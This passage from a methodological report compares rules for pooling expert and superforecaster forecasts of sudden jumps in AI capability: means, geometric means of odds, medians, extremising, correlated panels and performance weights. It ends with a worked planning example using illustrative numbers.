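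That makes the mean attractive for a rare, high-impact event. The forecaster who says 60% adds 15 points to the average, however low the other forecasts are. But a careless high forecast raises the mean just as much. In the discussion under *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post that argues for the mean, one reader imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who says one in ten. The average is about one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket seem worth buying. Another reader replies with a case where the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine calculate how rarely such a sequence would arise at random, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so an organiser has to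 ask the tenth person for reasons before choosing a rule.

The geometric mean of odds is better suited to forecasters who have considered much the same evidence and differ mainly in how they turned it into a number. It also gives the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after pooling. If a new result leads all four forecasters to triple their odds of a jump, the pooled estimate rises from 10.6% to 26.3% in either order. Under the mean of probabilities, the estimate is 35.3% if they update first and 45.1% if they pool first.

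The geometric mean of odds is also inconsistent because the resulting probabilities may not add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three companies will make the next jump, and each of three experts gives a different company a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of their odds gives each company about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Rescaling fixes the total, but the first company's chance then depends on whether anyone asked about the other two. The arithmetic mean gives each company a third, so it needs no rescaling.

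A median works well when some panelists may have misread the question, because a wild answer can't move it far. But a minority's warning can also have no effect on the estimate, as in the Delphi example where two of ten experts had seen an important experiment.

Extremising assumes that forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. If several people have each found a separate reason to expect an event, the group should be more confident than its average member. According to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015), the right amount of extremising depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. If they have all read the same papers, there is little reason to extremise.

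For jumps there is a further problem, because 50% is usually the wrong starting point. If two people began with the same probability, π, and then saw independent evidence, Tammet and colleagues give the combined odds as

*o*₁ × *o*₂ × (1 − π)/π

Suppose two forecasters now both put the probability of a jump at 10%. If they started at 50%, each has found strong evidence against a jump, and the combined probability is 1.2%. If they started at 1%, each has found strong evidence for one, and the combined probability is 55%. Ordinary extremising would push the estimate below 10% in both cases. An organiser should therefore ask forecasters for their starting base rates, and should not extremise forecasts of rare events without knowing them.

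Tests on ordinary questions help little in choosing between the rules. *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced the test of AI forecasters, pooled forecasts from three models. The median had a Brier score of 0.197 and the geometric mean of odds 0.194, a difference well within the margin of error of about 0.024. One participant in the discussion of *Average probabilities, not log odds* says that data from Metaculus favour the median or the average of log-odds over the mean on yes-or-no questions. But a rule that improves the average score over hundreds of ordinary questions can still suppress a correct warning about a rare, important event. For estimating expected losses from a jump, the mean is the more sensible default once the organiser has checked the reasons behind the extreme forecasts. Reporting the geometric mean of odds beside it shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of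 rule.

### Averaging percentiles and averaging distributions

Averaging two forecasters' percentiles for the date of a jump can produce a 90% range of years that both consider very unlikely. For example, if one gives 2028, 2030 and 2032 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and the other gives 2048, 2050 and 2052, the averages are 2038, 2040 and 2042.

The organiser can instead average the distributions, which means averaging the two forecasters' probabilities of a jump by each year. The first forecaster gives a 95% chance by 2032 and the second gives almost none, so the pooled chance is about 47.5%. Averaging percentiles would put it close to zero. A planner deciding whether to have safeguards ready by 2032 would therefore get opposite advice depending on which method the organiser used.

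Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, call averaging percentiles "a very common and rather severe mistake". Colson and Cooke report how the method performed on the seed questions of 33 expert panels. The pooled ranges failed the 0.05 calibration test in 18 panels, including nine where they scored below 0.001. Across 49 panels, the error in the best guess was also about 29% larger when Cooke and colleagues averaged the experts' medians than when they averaged the distributions and took the median of the result.

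Averaging distributions has the opposite weakness. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) explains that the average is too wide even if every forecaster is well calibrated. Averaging percentiles gives a narrower result, which helps when the individual ranges are wide enough but hurts when they are too narrow. The paper proposes a compromise between the two methods. Averaging distributions is the safer choice here because experts' ranges are usually too narrow and a jump would be in the tail.

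### Adamczewski's reanalysis of the AI Impacts survey

These choices make a large difference to the best-known survey of AI researchers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which researchers gave much later dates for AI automating every occupation than for AI outperforming people at every task. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, but earlier analyses kept them separate and averaged the researchers' distributions. Adamczewski combined them and used the median:

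| Question and pooling rule | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The first row gives a one-in-five chance by 2031, and the last row gives the same chance 17 years later. Part of that difference comes from merging the questions and part from the pooling rule. For every question Adamczewski plotted, the median gave later dates than the mean at the early end and earlier dates at the late end. The reason is clearest for the occupations question, where a large majority of researchers gave very low probabilities for 2040 and 2060 while a minority gave high ones. The high answers pull up the mean but hardly affect the median.

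Taking the mean of the years themselves would have given an absurd result. Among researchers who gave a date for a 50% chance of automating every occupation, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was 784,000 years, because a few people wrote enormous numbers. The median avoids this problem, and it gives the same curve whether the analyst takes it across years or across probabilities. Adamczewski chose it for that convenience and had very low confidence that it improved on the mean.

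The geometric mean of odds was unusable on the raw data, because for nearly every year some researchers' curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 100%. Adamczewski tried limiting how extreme the probabilities could be. The geometric mean roughly matched the ordinary mean when the limits were 10% and 90%, so that any forecast below 10% counted as 10% and any above 90% counted as 90%. Anyone who uses the ordinary mean in effect treats forecasts beyond those limits as too extreme to trust.

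The type of curve fitted to each researcher's answers barely affected the pooled result. Adamczewski recommends publishing the spread of opinion alongside any pooled figure. The median researcher gave a 20% chance by 2048, but a quarter of researchers gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%.

### How many independent forecasters a panel contains

Large panels seem to offer safety in numbers, but their members read the same papers, follow the same news and often know one another. If each person's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average error among *n* people is

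σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)/*n*

The panel is therefore as precise as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people, the same formula that applies to correlated benchmark questions. With 50 experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 50/25.5, or about two people. Recruiting another 450 experts of the same kind would barely change that number. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise found that the upper limits on what dependent sources can contribute tend to be "remarkably low".

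Adding one independent forecaster can therefore improve the estimate a lot. Suppose an economist is only as accurate as a single member of the panel of 50, but makes errors unrelated to the panel's. The panel counts as 1.96 people and the economist as one, so the economist should get 1/2.96 of the weight, or about a third. If each person's date for a milestone has a typical error of ten years, the panel's average has an error of 7.1 years. Adding the economist with that weight cuts the error to 5.8 years, while adding the other 450 experts instead would cut it only to 7.08.

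Averaging all the forecasts together would give the economist just 2% of the weight. Pooling forecasts within each group first and then combining the groups is better, because the result doesn't depend on how many people of each kind answered the invitation. For AI forecasting systems, a group might be all the systems built on the same underlying model.

The correlation between forecasters' errors is hard to measure from their opinions alone, since two people can agree because they are both right. Estimating it properly requires past questions with known answers, and there are few about jumps. An organiser can instead try several plausible values. With a correlation of 0.1, for example, the panel of 50 counts as 8.5 people and the economist deserves about 11% of the weight.

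### Errors that everyone shares

Weights can't correct a mistake that all the forecasters make. Write each person's error as a shared part, *b*, plus an individual part, *e*ᵢ. Because the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1, the error of the weighted average is

*b* + Σ *w*ᵢ × *e*ᵢ

Good weights can shrink the second term, but they don't change *b*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's XPT, experts gave the four AI results an average probability of only 24.6%, and superforecasters gave less, so no weighted average of the two groups could have exceeded 24.6%.

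Forecasters who disagree widely can still share an error. LEAP's panellists disagreed substantially about the hard programming test, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes, yet their median forecast was far too low.

An organiser could try to correct the pooled forecast using past results. Suppose that, over many past questions, events that a panel gave a 10% chance happened 20% of the time. The true odds were then 2.25 times the panel's odds (0.25/0.111). Multiplying the odds of a new 12.5% forecast by the same factor raises the forecast to 24.3%.

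Correcting for a panel's past error helps if the panel still makes that error, but the correction could overshoot. The panel may have learned from its mistakes, as superforecasters seem to have done on AI since 2022. The error may also be limited to one subject. A correction based on the XPT's AI questions would have made its climate forecasts worse, because those were already too optimistic. And underestimating steady progress is a different error from underestimating jumps. If a panel expected scores to rise by 10 points a year and they rose by 20, its forecasts of the trend need correcting, but its forecasts of sudden jumps above that trend may be accurate or even too high.

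A partial correction reduces the largest possible error. Multiplying the odds by 1.5, the square root of 2.25, raises the estimate from 12.5% to 17.6%. This is about five points too high if the old error has disappeared, and about seven points too low if it persists in full. Applying either no correction or the full correction risks an error of about 12 points. The organiser should also publish the uncorrected figure, so that anyone who doubts the correction can remove it.

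### Performance weights, equal weights and a blend

Economists have long known that weights estimated from past accuracy often do worse than a plain average, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes a 2004 study by Stock and Watson in which the best methods for combining economic forecasts often adapted little or not at all to past data. It also gives Smith and Wallis's explanation that estimating the weights adds error.

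A rough estimate of the best weights can beat equal weights when forecasters differ greatly in accuracy, but equal weights are often better when their accuracy is similar. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors with standard deviations of 10 and 11. The best weight on the first is 54.8%, but equal weights increase the variance of the combined error by only 1%. If the organiser's estimate of the best weight is off by more than about five points, equal weights do better. If the standard deviations are instead 10 and 30, the best weight on the first is 90%, and equal weights produce nearly three times the variance of the best weights. An organiser who mistakenly chose 70% would still do much better than with equal weights.

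*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that the usual statistical tests have great difficulty telling two sets of weights apart, because variation in the underlying forecasts can swamp the effect of the weights. The puzzle therefore doesn't prove that all forecasters are equally good. In *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), Qian, Rolling and colleagues suggest treating the plain average as one more candidate forecast, so that a method that weights by performance can move towards it when no forecaster stands out.

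Performance weights have a better record in risk analysis, but they still need enough test questions. Colson and Cooke found that the weights consistently identified the more accurate experts only when analysts used more than 70% of the available test questions to set them. They also describe a panel on surgical procedures in which equal weights did better on the held-out questions at every split they tried. The best expert on that panel had a calibration score of only 0.03, so there was no well-calibrated expert to give more weight to.

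Between the two extremes, an organiser can begin with equal weights and move away from them as evidence accumulates. *A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007) describes a 1986 proposal by Clemen and Winkler to pull estimated weights towards equality in this way. A simple version for *n* sources is

weight = (1 − *k*) × 1/*n* + *k* × performance weight, where *k* = *N*/(*N* + *N*₀)

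Here *N* is the number of independent, relevant questions with known answers, and *N*₀ is the number at which the organiser would give performance weights and equal weights the same influence. Suppose there are four sources, one of them has a performance weight of 70%, and *N*₀ is 20. That source's final weight is 25% with no record, 34% after five questions, 48% after 20 and 59% after 60. *N*₀ is a judgment, so the organiser should fix it before seeing the scores.

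Blending forecasts does not guarantee better ones. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) reports that, in a comparison on financial data, one blending method had an advantage at short horizons, but no blending method clearly beat the others at longer ones.

Performance weights make sense when forecasters have answered at least 20 or so relevant, independent questions and their scores differ greatly. If they have no common record or their scores are close, equal weights make sense. Forecasts of AI jumps are much closer to the case for equal weights, because a year of correlated benchmark questions may be worth only about three independent ones. With *N*₀ at 20, *k* is 0.13 after one such year, so the blend stays close to equal weights.

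Some organisers use their own judgment instead of scores. When Epoch AI combined published forecasts of AI timelines, its staff each estimated the probability that a model's assumptions were essentially accurate, or that a forecaster was well calibrated on the question, and based the weights on these estimates. Giving explicit probabilities makes the judgment visible, but staff who share a view of AI will probably share its errors.

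### A worked case with four sources

The following case uses illustrative numbers, not real forecasts. A planner wants the chance that, within two years, a single advance will move a broad measure of AI ability at least five years ahead of its trend. The planner has already pooled the forecasts within each group:

| Source | Illustrative forecast |
|---|---|
| AI researchers | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 4% |
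| Company leaders | 30% |
| Trend line, from how often the measure has jumped before | 2% |

The planner tries three sets of weights. The first weights the forecasts equally, on the assumption that they don't differ usefully in reliability. The second, based on track records, uses the blend. Its hypothetical performance weights are 45% for researchers, 30% for superforecasters, 5% for leaders and 20% for the trend line, and it assumes a record generous enough to make *k* 0.5. The third gives more weight to researchers and leaders because they would see the early experiments.

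| Scheme | Researchers | Superforecasters | Leaders | Trend line | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 12.0% | 7.7% |
| Track record | 35% | 27.5% | 15% | 22.5% | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Access to experiments | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 17.4% | 13.7% |

The estimates range from 7.1% to 17.4%, a factor of about 2.5. Moving from equal weights to the track-record scheme changes the mean by less than two percentage points, while changing the pooling rule lowers the estimate by more than four. The weight on company leaders has the largest effect, because their forecast is furthest from the rest.

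Whether any of this matters depends on the decision. Suppose a jump would cause $200 million of damage that preparation could prevent. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of a jump is greater than the cost divided by $200 million:

| Cost of preparing | Chance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 5% | All six estimates favour preparing |
| $20 million | 10% | All three means favour it, but only one geometric mean does |
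| $30 million | 15% | Only the mean under the access scheme favours it |

The planner can buy the $10 million measure without settling how to weight the forecasts. An error shared by the forecasts wouldn't change that decision unless it was large. If the true odds are half of what the equally weighted mean implies, the chance is 6.4%, still above 5%. If they are double, the chance is 21.4%, and the $30 million measure becomes worthwhile too. A shared error of that size would matter more than the choice between these three weighting schemes.

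For the $30 million measure, the planner might do better to investigate the leaders' evidence first, perhaps by paying an independent laboratory to repeat their experiments. The calculation here assumes, as the mean does, that each weight is the chance that the source's forecast is the right one. It also assumes that the investigation would reveal whether the leaders are right. If they are, preparing has an expected net benefit of $30 million (30% of $200 million, minus the cost). If they are not, the other forecasts average at most 9%, so the planner should not buy the measure.

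Under equal weights, the planner would not prepare without an investigation, so investigating is worth 25% of $30 million, or $7.5 million. Under the track-record scheme, it is worth 15% of $30 million, or $4.5 million. Under the access scheme, the expected net benefit is $4.8 million from preparing straight away and $12 million from investigating first, so investigating is worth $7.2 million. The three schemes lead to different decisions about whether to buy the measure now, but under all of them an investigation is worthwhile if it costs less than $4.5 million.
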